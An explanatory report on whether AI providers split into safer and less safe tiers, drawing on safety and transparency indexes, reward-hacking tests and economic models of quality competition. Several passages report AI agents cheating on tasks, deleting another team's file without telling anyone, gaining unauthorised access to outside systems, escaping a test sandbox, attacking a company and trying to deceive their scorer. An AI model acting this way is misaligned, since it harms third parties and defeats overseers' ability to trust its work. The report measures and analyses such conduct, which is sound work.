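# Do AI Providers Separate into Safer and Less Safe Groups? Competition, Buyers, Regulation and Compliance Costs

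## What does it mean for AI providers to separate on safety and transparency?

An AI provider is a company that develops an AI model and offers it to others through a subscription, paid access or a download. Providers differ in how much they spend on preventing harm, how much they disclose and how fully they meet their legal duties. Companies in any industry differ in these ways, but a stronger claim about AI is that the market divides into providers with high levels of safety or transparency and providers with low levels, with few in between. Whether this is true matters to businesses choosing a supplier and to governments considering a minimum legal standard, which may change nothing for careful companies and a great deal for the rest.

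### Who sells what to whom

The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* divides the industry into layers: chips, cloud computing, data, foundation models (large general models that others build on) and applications. Providers work in the foundation-model layer, and many also sell applications. The OECD counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Only 8 reached what it calls the economic frontier, meaning that nobody offered better performance at the same price.

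The best-known providers are the frontier laboratories, which train the most capable models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead this group. The papers Anthropic filed in October 2026, before listing its shares, show most clearly what such a company sells. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) describes a platform on which other companies build their own tools, an agent that writes software, and an agent for office work. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task of many steps with little supervision. 极客公园's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), a Chinese account of the filing, reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by use and 20% from subscriptions. Nearly half of the revenue came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with Anthropic for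 users.

Estimates of AI providers' market shares vary a good deal depending on who makes them. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in its *2026* (2026) that businesses were spending $177 billion on AI by September 2026 and that 69% of it went to the frontier laboratories. It estimated that Anthropic received 55% of the money businesses paid to connect their own software to a model, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. An earlier survey by a16z, an investor in OpenAI, put OpenAI's share of business spending on models at about 56%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*. The surveys differ in date and probably in what they measured, but each investor reported the largest share for a company it had invested in.

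Enterprise specialists sell to organisations with particular needs for control. Cohere (2026) describes its buyers as regulated industries and governments, and offers to install its models on a customer's own machines so the customer's data can stay there.

Open-weight developers publish their models' trained parameters, called weights, for anyone to download and run. Chinese companies took 89% of what US businesses spent on open models in 2026, and Moonshot AI's Kimi alone took 61%, according to a Chinese report on Menlo Ventures' survey, 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026). Open models are cheap, so their share of use is much larger than their share of spending. Menlo Ventures put them at 19% of business use and 4% of spending. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives customers access to many models through one connection, they handled 78% of all tokens (the chunks of text by which providers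 meter use) in the week of November 23, 2026. Closed models still took nearly three-quarters of the spending there, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). OpenRouter's customers are only part of the market and may not be typical of it.

A company can belong to more than one of these groups. In October 2026, Meta released a closed frontier model, Muse Wonder, and three days later published the weights of another, Muse Spark Open (Patience, 2026, *Patience on AI*). Anyone who claims that "open" providers are less safe than "closed" ones has to decide first which group Meta belongs to.

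Downstream firms build a provider's model into their own products or operations. The US company Cursor, for instance, developed its coding product on a Chinese open-weight model. Many people therefore use a model without having chosen it or knowing who made it. In Menlo's survey, 10% of AI developers trained models further for their own purposes, up from 6% a year before. The original provider's safety tests do not cover these altered models. *Contested Ground* (Asoni, Farronato and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of business leaders, which found that their organisations were using several providers at once.

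### Safety investment, transparency and compliance

Responsibility in an AI company is at least three separate things, though people often speak of it as one. Safety investment is the money, staff or computing power a provider commits, or the delay it accepts, to reduce the chance or size of harm from a model. Transparency is what a provider discloses about how its models are built, tested, governed and used. Compliance means meeting the duties set by law, contract or a code the provider has signed.

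Safety investment, transparency and compliance can each rise without the other two. A provider might hold back a finished model for two months to train it to refuse requests for help with biological weapons. If no law requires the delay and the company never mentions it, its safety investment has risen, but outsiders see only a late product. A provider that voluntarily publishes the results of tests it ran last year informs the public, but its model is as dangerous as before. A provider that missed a deadline for filing its contact details confidentially with a regulator meets its duty when it files them, but neither its models nor the public's knowledge of them changes.

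In practice, one action often affects two of the three. US securities law requires a company to file a registration statement, such as Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), before it sells shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in this filing incidents in which its model had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security testing. The legal duty to file made Anthropic more transparent. The disclosure did not itself make a repeat less likely, though embarrassment or a worried investor might.

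Doing well on one of the three can even make a provider look worse on another. A provider that tests thoroughly and publishes the bad results may look worse than a rival that never ran the tests. A ranking that adds the three into one score can hide this, and two providers with the same total may have little in common.

### Separation, pooling and a smooth spread

Separation is a market outcome in which some providers choose high safety or transparency and others choose low. In pooling, all providers choose about the same level, whether high or low. Providers may also be spread along the scale without dividing into groups.

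Providers have separated when their scores form two groups with a wide gap between them. Comparing the average scores of the top and bottom halves can't show this, because evenly spread scores can produce the same averages. For example, if ten providers score 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100, the lower five average 30 and the upper five average 80. In another market, five providers score between 28 and 32 and five between 78 and 82, and the averages are again 30 and 80. Only the second market has separated, because its two groups are 46 points apart, while the halves of the first are divided by just the 10 points between the providers at 50 and 60.

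Economists also use "separate" and "pool" to describe what sellers let buyers see. In the model of *Insuring the Fallback* (2026), providers promise that competent people will step in when the AI fails, but some only pretend to have such people. The paper finds that a pledge to pay damages can separate the two groups. Competent providers expect to pay less often, so if the pledge is the right size, they accept a certificate that carries it and the pretenders don't. This works only if the provider pays the damages itself, or if an insurer has checked the provider and charges it for its risk. In *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), by contrast, sellers of poor AI systems pool with sellers of good ones by posting the same price, so buyers can't infer quality from price. Likewise, if every AI provider published a similar-looking safety framework (its policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests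 for and what it will do if it finds them), they would pool on that piece of transparency but might still differ widely in what they spend on safety.

Clusters of providers with a real gap between them would be evidence of separation. This is hard to establish with so few companies, because wide gaps can appear by chance. If eight providers' scores fell at random between 0 and 100, the widest gap between neighbours would average about 29 points. A gap on a single chart is therefore weak evidence. It is more convincing if it appears on several measures that do not share their inputs.

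Separation would also mean that the clusters last, with mostly the same companies on the same side through several generations of models. The OECD found that developers hold a place on the economic frontier for only a few months at a time. Safety scores may fluctuate too, falling when a provider releases a model before its documentation is ready and rising when it catches up a quarter later.

The last requirement, and the hardest to satisfy, is that the groups differ in their choices and not only in their resources. Anthropic had 5,300 employees in September 2026, whereas a small developer that publishes no study of its model's dangers may have decided against one or may have nobody to write it. If high scores simply follow size, the market is divided into rich and poor companies, and that calls for different remedies. Comparing companies of similar revenue partly addresses this problem,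 as does looking at actions that cost little, such as adopting a particular legal form. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its shareholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and against a stated public purpose. It has also given a trust without a financial stake the power to elect most of its board. A company doesn't need great wealth to adopt such a structure, so adopting it is a choice. How much the structure improves safety is a separate question, and the founders' own company will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other questions put to shareholders.

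### What a buyer can judge

Whether safety is profitable depends partly on whether buyers can see it. Economists sort the qualities of a product by when the buyer can judge them. A buyer can judge the cut of a coat before purchase, and the quality of a restaurant meal after eating it. A product whose quality the buyer cannot fully judge even after using it is called a credence good. House wiring is an example, and *The Graded Kilobyte* (2026) uses it as a model for AI. Homeowners could not tell sound wiring from a fire hazard by looking, so in 1894 insurers set up Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical products and mark the ones that passed.

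AI models have qualities of all these kinds. Buyers can check price and speed directly. They can also judge a fair amount of a model's performance by trying it on their own data before paying, at some cost, as *Machine Learning Model Trading with Verification under Information Asymmetry* (2026) analyses. Once a firm uses a model, it soon learns how often a coding agent breaks things or a chatbot invents a fact, and reviewers and public benchmarks help. For these reasons, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that the day-to-day safety of consumer AI products is fairly visible to customers.

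Buyers seem able to learn about common faults through use, but not about rare, severe ones. Suppose one provider's model fails seriously once in ten million requests and a rival's once in a hundred million. A firm that sends a million requests a year has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure that year with the first model and a 99% chance with the second. A year of use would therefore reveal little about which is safer, even though the rival's model fails a tenth as often. Other dangers are even harder to observe, such as whether a skilled attacker could get around the model's refusals, or whether it behaves as well unwatched as it does in tests. For these, AI safety is a credence good, meaning that buyers cannot judge it even after use and must rely on someone else's assessment. The usual answer is certification, in which an outside body confirms that a product or company meets a stated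 standard. Certification is less settled for AI than for electrical goods, because a toaster's design stays the same after a laboratory approves it, while a provider may retrain its model a month later.

### Who bears the harm

Even a buyer with perfect information may have no reason to pay for safety if the harm falls on someone else, but some harm comes back to the buyer. Suppose a shop's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that an item can be returned after a year. The customer loses money first, but can complain, demand a refund, sue or shop elsewhere. Much of the loss therefore falls on the shop in the end, which gives it a reason to want a better model. Anthropic lists invented answers among the risks of its business, and a provider whose model gives fewer of them can use that to attract buyers.

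When a cyberattacker pays for a model and uses it to break into a hospital, the damage falls on the hospital and its patients. This is external harm, meaning harm to people who are neither the buyer nor the seller. To the attacker, a model that refuses to help is a worse product, and a provider that blocks the request loses a sale. The lost revenue could be substantial. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies, which would be roughly $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion of the first half's $16.3 billion. That figure covers all kinds of violations, most of which may have been far less serious than a cyberattack. Open-weight developers have even less control over misuse because they cannot cut off someone who runs the model on a private machine.

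External harm can also occur without a malicious buyer, as the unauthorised access during Anthropic's own testing showed. The most extreme disasters would affect everyone, and no customer's contract puts a price on them. Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

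### What could drive providers apart or together

Five forces might produce a division or prevent one. Buyers may differ in what they will pay for safety. A bank may want more of it than a hobbyist does, which leaves room for both kinds of provider, and the OECD expects worries about security and safety to become a growing barrier to adoption. Information matters because buyers will not pay extra for safety unless a careful provider can prove its care. Law and liability may lift the least safe providers through a minimum standard, the level of safety a provider must legally meet to sell, or may widen the gap if the rules cover only some companies or countries. Compliance costs may weigh more on small providers, because a report to a regulator takes much the same work whatever the company's sales. Rivalry can either widen the gap or narrow it. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra,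 2024) described leading models as close substitutes, at prices that by many accounts barely covered the cost of running them. A provider in that position may try to stand out by being safer, or may decide it can no longer afford to spend on safety.

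## Are today's providers divided, and along which lines?

Two indexes grade AI companies on their safety practices and their openness, and a newer project tests how the companies' models behave. All three show large differences between providers, but they don't group the same providers together.

### Nine companies and their safety grades

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, from company documents, news reports, outside benchmarks and a survey it sent to the companies. The reviewers judged each company against a fixed standard and chose their own weights for the indicators. The institute averaged their grades within each domain and then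 across domains, counting an A as 4.0, a C as 2.0 and an F as zero.

| Provider | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
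| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Risk assessment covers tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks. The current harms category covers benchmark results, safeguards and known incidents. Existential safety covers plans and research for keeping control of AI that equals or exceeds human abilities. Governance covers a company's legal structure and how it protects whistleblowers.

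No company earned more than a C+ overall. The Future of Life Institute describes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as the leaders and Meta, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud as the next tier. It gave the other three companies failing grades. The widest gap between adjacent scores is 0.69 points, between Google DeepMind and Meta. If the seven companies ranked between Anthropic and Mistral had scored at random between those two, the widest gap would have averaged about 0.79 points. The overall scores therefore fit a smooth spread as well as they fit tiers.

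The companies look more divided in some domains than in the total. In information sharing, the three leaders have a B- or better, and the next company has a D+. Anthropic publishes both its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything) and a specification of how its models should behave. OpenAI publishes a specification, xAI has released some system prompts, and the other six companies publish neither. Risk assessment has a similar gap. The leaders run tests on versions of their models that don't refuse harmful requests, bring in outside testers and pay people who report weaknesses. Meta does some of this, and the reviewers found little to assess at most of the other companies.

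Other domains show no such break. Safety framework grades fall from B- to F in fairly even steps. In existential safety, the providers nearly pool at a low level, with none graded above D+. According to the reviewers, even the three leaders had "no explicit safety strategy" and scored higher only because of their research and their support for outside researchers.

The providers divide differently on current harms, the domain closest to outcomes. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each have a C-, just behind OpenAI and Google DeepMind at C. The widest gap comes below the C- grades, which groups Z.ai and Alibaba with the leaders and Meta with DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral. Reviewers found Alibaba's benchmark results better than they had expected. They marked Meta down for its record on children's safety, including a $375 million jury finding, and xAI for reports that its Grok model had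 produced sexual abuse images of children on a large scale.

A gap between grades can also make the leaders look better than they are. No company ran controlled trials of how much its current flagship model helps people do harm, and almost none obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. One reviewer warned of "safety-washing", in which companies sell their products as safer than the alternatives even though they differ little on the largest risks. The C+ for risk assessment mostly shows that the other companies test very little, but a buyer could read it as a sign of adequate testing.

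### Thirteen companies and what they disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures only what companies disclose. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover the resources that go into a model (such as data, labour and electricity), 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover its use afterwards. For example, a company can earn a point by naming its five largest sources of licensed data or by disclosing how much water a training run consumed. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The models date from about May 2025, a year before the evidence for the Safety Index.

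The average score was 40.7. The researchers divided the companies into three groups:

- **High:** IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, with an average of 78.
- **Middle:** Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, with an average of 36.
- **Low:** Mistral, Midjourney (which makes an image generator) and xAI, with an average of 15.

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and disclosed six things that no other company did. AI21 Labs scored 66, and Writer must have scored about 73. The middle group scored between 26 and 46, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

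The widest gap, about 22 points, is between IBM and Writer, both in the high group, and the second widest, 20 points, is between AI21 Labs and the best of the middle group. If 13 companies were scattered at random between 14 and 95, the widest gap would average 21 points and the second widest 14. The 20-point gap is therefore some sign of a separate high group, though that group's members span 29 points. The evidence for dividing the middle group from the low group is weaker, because only about 9 points separate them.

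Business model seems to matter more for transparency than anything else Wan and colleagues compared. They found that companies focused on selling to other businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) were considerably more transparent than those that sold to consumers or to both. Business customers may demand more information. But four companies are a small sample, and the sample was partly self-selected. The researchers contacted 23 developers, and Cohere, an enterprise specialist, was among those that declined to take part. One company that declined argued that this kind of transparency was inappropriate for companies focused on enterprise customers. If the more secretive enterprise companies stayed out, the index overstates how open such companies are as a group.

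Companies that release their models' weights also scored higher on average, at about 50 against about 35 for the others. IBM and AI21 Labs, which averaged 81, account for the whole difference. The other three open developers, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30, below the closed companies' average. Those three are also far more influential, so a downstream firm that chooses a popular open-weight model shouldn't expect its developer to be open about much else.

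Companies that had signed the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI scored slightly higher than those that hadn't, mostly because they disclosed more about things like usage policies. American companies had a similar small lead over foreign ones for the same reason.

The largest developers had similar results. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, ranked in the middle of the index. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from an excellent one, which would mean they are pooling at a mediocre level. On the Safety Index, by contrast, Anthropic scores twice as high as Meta.

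### Why the fall in the average is hard to read

The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.7 in 2025. Some of the drop probably reflects companies disclosing less, but the researchers also changed most of the test. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 and stopped doing so in 2025. As for the test, the researchers kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones, and made the other 36 by rewording, merging or splitting older ones. They deliberately made some indicators stricter. A company could previously earn a point for describing its model's abilities in very general terms, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

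The companies changed as well. Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI were new to the index, and all of them scored below the average.

The way the researchers got their information also changed. In 2024, 14 companies wrote reports on themselves for the index, which included much that they had never published before. Only 7 did so in 2025, and the researchers searched public sources for the remaining 6. A company that stopped writing a report could therefore lose points without removing anything from its website. Mistral stopped and fell by 37 points, which fits this explanation. But Anthropic also stopped and fell by only 5, while Meta wrote a report and fell by 29. No single change accounts for the results, and we can't tell from the two averages alone how much of the drop is real.

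### The eight companies on both indexes

Eight companies appear on both indexes. Z.ai, the ninth company on the Safety Index, didn't respond when the transparency researchers contacted it under its other name, Zhipu AI.

| Provider | Safety Index score, 2026 | Transparency Index group, 2025 | Wrote its own transparency report | Answered the Safety Index survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Middle | No | Yes |
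| OpenAI | 2.28 | Middle | Yes | Yes |
| Google | 2.01 | Middle | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | Middle | Yes | Yes |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | Middle | No | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | Low | No | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | Middle | No | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | Low | No | No |

The two indexes match most closely at the bottom, where xAI and Mistral score badly on both. Anthropic also ranks above OpenAI on both, and in 2025 it disclosed almost everything that OpenAI disclosed, and more. The indexes differ most clearly on DeepSeek, which fails the Safety Index with less than a fifth of Anthropic's score but is in the same transparency group as Anthropic. The transparency researchers also put Google and Meta together in the middle group, although the widest break in Safety Index scores falls between them.

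The Safety Index doesn't cover IBM, Writer or AI21 Labs, the companies at the top of the transparency ranking. The Future of Life Institute chooses mainly companies with the most capable models. The two indexes therefore can't show whether the most transparent providers are also the safest.

Where the two indexes agree, they support each other less than they seem to, because their criteria overlap. Both give credit for a published system prompt, a whistleblower policy, rewards for reporting weaknesses, and disclosures about outside testing, so a company that publishes these things scores higher on both. The indexes are also a year apart, and most of the companies had replaced their flagship models by the time of the second, which makes the comparison less exact.

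### Do the indexes measure safety or paperwork?

The last two columns of the table suggest that the scores may partly reflect how willing companies are to provide information about themselves. The five companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's survey (Z.ai was the fifth) hold the first five places on the Safety Index, and the four that didn't answer hold the last four. On the Transparency Index, all three companies in the high group wrote their own reports, and none in the low group did. Responsible companies may be more willing to answer questions, or companies that answer may get better marks for the same behaviour.

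The Transparency Index gives an idea of how large this second effect could be. After receiving their first scores, companies could clarify, correct or add to their disclosures. Scores then rose by nearly 10 points on average, and AI21 Labs gained 19. Without that gain it would have had 47 points, one more than the best of the middle group. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that effort considerably influences the scores. Such gains are legitimate in an index of transparency, but it would be a mistake to read the scores as a ranking of safety.

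For the six companies that wrote no report, the researchers searched for information themselves and also ran an AI agent. On average, the agent found relevant information they had missed on 13 indicators per company and missed information they had found on 8. The researchers combined the two searches before scoring, but a low score for a company that doesn't cooperate may still partly mean that its disclosures are hard to find.

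The Safety Index aims to grade what companies do, but it mostly has to rely on what they publish. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell a company with poor practices from one that merely discloses little. The institute can't verify what companies report, and its reviewers can't see most of what companies invest in safety. The index leaves out spending on protecting models from theft, for example, because companies rarely disclose it.

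This gives written policies a lot of influence. xAI has a published safety framework and got a D for it, while DeepSeek has none and got an F. The reviewers criticised xAI's framework for naming nobody with the authority to act on it, which makes its limits "effectively non-binding". In practice the two companies may be equally unconstrained. Two of the other indicators have even less to do with conduct, because they cover things a careful company could decline to do. One is whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and the other is whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it would be safe.

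The problem may be worse for Chinese providers. American companies often publish voluntary policies, while Chinese companies must carry out security assessments and file information with regulators, which may leave no public record. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese rules to make the comparison fairer, but warns that a fair comparison is difficult.

The institute also keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the seven reviewers disagreed. If some gave Meta a C and others an F, the gap between Meta and Google DeepMind would mean much less than if all seven had given Meta a D+.

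These documents are still evidence of safety work, though the amount of work behind them varies. A company can't honestly publish results from a biological risk test it hasn't run, and a contract with an outside tester commits it to more than a statement of principles does. A published threshold also gives journalists and regulators a standard to hold the company to. Finding out whether companies differ in practice as well as in their documents requires testing their models.

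### How the models behave in tests

Gray Swan, an AI security company, does this with 17 benchmarks in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. One measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats on a task by fooling whatever checks its work or by breaking a rule to reach the goal. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without telling anyone. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 such scenarios, repeating each version five times.

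| Provider | Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

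OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. Four open-weight models cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs, and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) names Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot AI as developers of open models near the bottom. At first sight, these results support the Safety Index, because its two highest-scoring companies do best, Google comes next with its newest models, and xAI does very badly.

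Google doesn't fit the pattern because its own models differ so much. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, a difference of about 55 percentage points, while the best models of OpenAI and Google are only about 7 points apart. A customer who chose Google for its third place on the Safety Index could get a model that cheats less than Claude Opus 5 or one that cheats more than Grok. The difference between the Gemini models may be partly due to age, since Anthropic's cheating rate also fell from 14.1% with Opus 5 to 4.1% with Opus 5.5. It may also be partly due to cost, since Google uses the name Flash for its faster and cheaper models. If cost is the reason, a market could have a safer and a less safe tier even if every provider sold both.

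The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so the order of the leading models is uncertain. The gap between these models and Grok 4.7 or Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large to be due to chance.

Rankings also change with the test. Another Gray Swan benchmark covers indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or file for an agent to follow. Google's newest models were among the most resistant, while attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded in 94.3% of cases when attackers had 15 attempts. On requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, a single attempt to bypass the safeguards succeeded 1.4% and 2.9% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7% and 6.2% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

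The UK government's AI Security Institute found a different order again when it tested earlier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 11.4% to 14.1% for three OpenAI models and 9.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, over 475 runs each, so all four were close together. The institute also found that models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. CyberScoop reports that the more capable models weren't more likely to cheat, and that the researchers suspect training methods are the cause. If they are right, a provider can reduce cheating by training its models differently, without giving up capability.

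A good test result may not reflect a company's wider record either. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark broke out of their closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the program that scored them. This was one of the year's most prominent cases of cheating, yet OpenAI had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test that December. OpenAI may have learned from the incident, or the test may be too unlike the conditions that led to it. Because Gray Swan tested newer models, its results don't show which explanation is right.

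Gray Swan also has commercial ties to companies it ranks. It funds its public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it sells private tests to AI developers and names Anthropic and OpenAI as users of its platform. It keeps the test questions private, which makes it harder to train a model on them, but regular customers could still have more practice with its style of attack. The UK institute's results are useful here because it is a public body, and it found no such lead for OpenAI.

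### Groups, a spread or a difference in resources

If the market had divided into two groups, each company would fall on the same side of most measures, and some do. Anthropic and OpenAI have the best or nearly the best results for both safety practices and cheating. xAI is at or near the bottom of both indexes and of Gray Swan's cheating test, and Mistral does badly on both indexes. The companies in between do well on some measures and badly on others. Meta is well behind Google on the Safety Index but in the same transparency group. Z.ai's C- for current harms puts it just behind OpenAI, but its open model was among the worst for cheating. Google's models fall on both sides of the cheating test.

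Today's providers are better described as a spread, with fairly stable ends and a shifting middle, than as two groups. The main exception is disclosure about safety. On the Safety Index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind score well above the other six companies in information sharing and risk assessment, and the reviewers described "clear tiers" in risk assessment. This may be partly because disclosure is often a yes-or-no matter, such as whether a company has a published whistleblower policy, and a few such choices can make scores diverge faster than the underlying practices do.

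The choice of companies could also hide a division. The two indexes together cover 14 companies, while the OECD counts 47 developers, and nobody has graded most of the rest. If those ungraded companies disclose as little as they appear to, the market might divide into a few companies that disclose much and many that don't, with only a small share in the middle of the present rankings.

Resources explain some of the pattern. Testing a model for biological risks requires specialists, and the companies with the fullest programmes are large. One company told the transparency researchers that its team was too busy to write a report. But Writer and AI21 Labs disclosed far more than Google, Amazon and Meta, despite being much smaller. Wan and colleagues conclude that a company's transparency mostly reflects how much it prioritises it.

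Lack of resources doesn't seem to explain the results on the cheap items either. Publishing a system prompt costs next to nothing, yet most companies on the Safety Index don't do it. Z.ai answered the institute's 35 survey questions, while Alibaba and xAI, which have plenty of staff, did not. Lack of money might explain a thin testing programme at a small developer such as Mistral, but it can't explain why Meta, one of the richest companies in the world, scored half as much as Anthropic.

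## When does competition produce both a safer and a less safe tier?

Competing providers may choose different levels of safety even if all of them could afford the highest. If two providers sell equally capable and equally safe models, they can only compete on price, and a price war leaves neither with a profit. Economists developed this argument for products in general around 1980, assuming that buyers can see how good each product is. For now, we assume that buyers can also see how safe each AI model is, although often they can't.

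### Why providers avoid matching each other

The argument concerns vertical differentiation, in which buyers agree on which products are better but differ in how much they would pay for higher quality. If two models cost the same and differ only in safety, every buyer chooses the safer one. But a hospital might pay a lot for the extra safety, while a student who wants help with a birthday poem might pay almost nothing for it.

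Jaskold Gabszewicz and Thisse (1979), in *Price competition, quality and income disparities*, analysed a market with two firms whose products were close substitutes and cost nothing to make. The buyers had the same tastes but different incomes. Shaked and Sutton (1982), in *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation*, then let firms choose their products' quality. In their model, firms first decide whether to enter the market, then how good to make their product, and finally what to charge. Shaked and Sutton chose this order because a firm can change its price at will but must alter its production to change quality. Similarly, an AI provider can cut its price overnight but needs longer to retrain a model.

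When firms choose quality, they have to consider how it will affect the prices they can charge later. If both offer the same quality, either can take the whole market by charging slightly less, so they undercut each other until the price equals the cost and neither makes a profit. If their qualities differ, the higher-quality firm can charge more to the buyers who care most about quality, and the other can keep the buyers who care least. Each firm therefore gains by choosing a different quality from the other's.

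### A worked example

Suppose each buyer values safety at some θ between 0 and 1, with all values equally common. A buyer who purchases a model gains θ times its safety, minus its price. Buyers choose the model that gives them the larger gain, or neither if both would give them a loss. The providers have no costs. One provider, the leader, offers the highest possible safety level, 1, and a rival can choose any level up to that.

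The rival's best choice is 4/7 (about 0.57). The leader then charges 0.25 and the rival 0.071. A buyer with a valuation of about 0.42 gains equally from either model, so the 58% of buyers above that valuation choose the leader. A buyer at 0.125 gains nothing from the rival's model, so the 29% between 0.125 and 0.42 choose the rival and the rest buy neither. The leader earns 0.146 and the rival 0.021. Neither provider can earn more by changing its own price. For instance, the leader would earn 0.14 if it charged 0.20 or 0.30.

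Other choices would leave the rival worse off:

| Rival's safety | Leader's price | Rival's price | Leader's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.378 | 0.057 | 0.205 | 0.015 |
| 0.57 (4/7) | 0.250 | 0.071 | 0.146 | 0.021 |
| 0.90 | 0.065 | 0.029 | 0.042 | 0.009 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a safety level of 0.30, the rival has a poor product that few people will pay much for. At 0.90, its product is good but so close to the leader's that both must charge low prices. If the rival matches the leader exactly, prices fall to cost, which is zero here. In general, a rival with safety level s earns s(1 − s)/(4 − s)², which is highest at s = 4/7. Choi and Shin (1992) derived the 4/7 result in *A Comment on a Model of Vertical Product Differentiation* and found that, at that level, the rival charges 2/7 of the leader's price.

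In the example, the less safe tier gets a third of all sales but only an eighth of the revenue. Similarly, open-weight models have a much larger share of business use than of spending. But businesses may choose these models to save money or keep control of their data, so the similarity doesn't prove that buyers are sorting themselves by how much they value safety.

The fraction 4/7 depends on some buyers going without a product. That may be unrealistic for AI, because an unsafe model can still be very useful. In the textbook *The Theory of Industrial Organization* (1988), Tirole covers the case in which every buyer buys one of the two products. The rival's profit then keeps growing as the quality gap widens, so it chooses the lowest quality available. Suppose both AI models are so useful that nobody goes without one, and buyers value safety by the same amounts as before. The rival then offers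 no safety but still takes a third of the market at a price of 0.33, while the leader charges 0.67. Tirole calls this extreme result "not very robust", because a product of very low quality may find no buyers. The tendency of firms to choose different qualities is more robust.

The result also depends on how much buyers differ. *Quality Choice in Models of Vertical Differentiation* (Wauthy, 1996) showed that the rival chooses 4/7 of the leader's quality only if the keenest buyer values quality at least 8.66 times as much as the least keen. If the ratio is five, the rival chooses half the leader's quality, and if it is three, a quarter. When buyers are more alike, they switch firms more easily, so the rival has to set its quality further below the leader's to avoid a price war. If the ratio is below two, the rival can't sell anything, whatever quality it chooses. A market made up only of banks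 could therefore have a wider gap between tiers than one of banks and hobbyists, or have no less safe tier at all.

### Two tiers or a ladder

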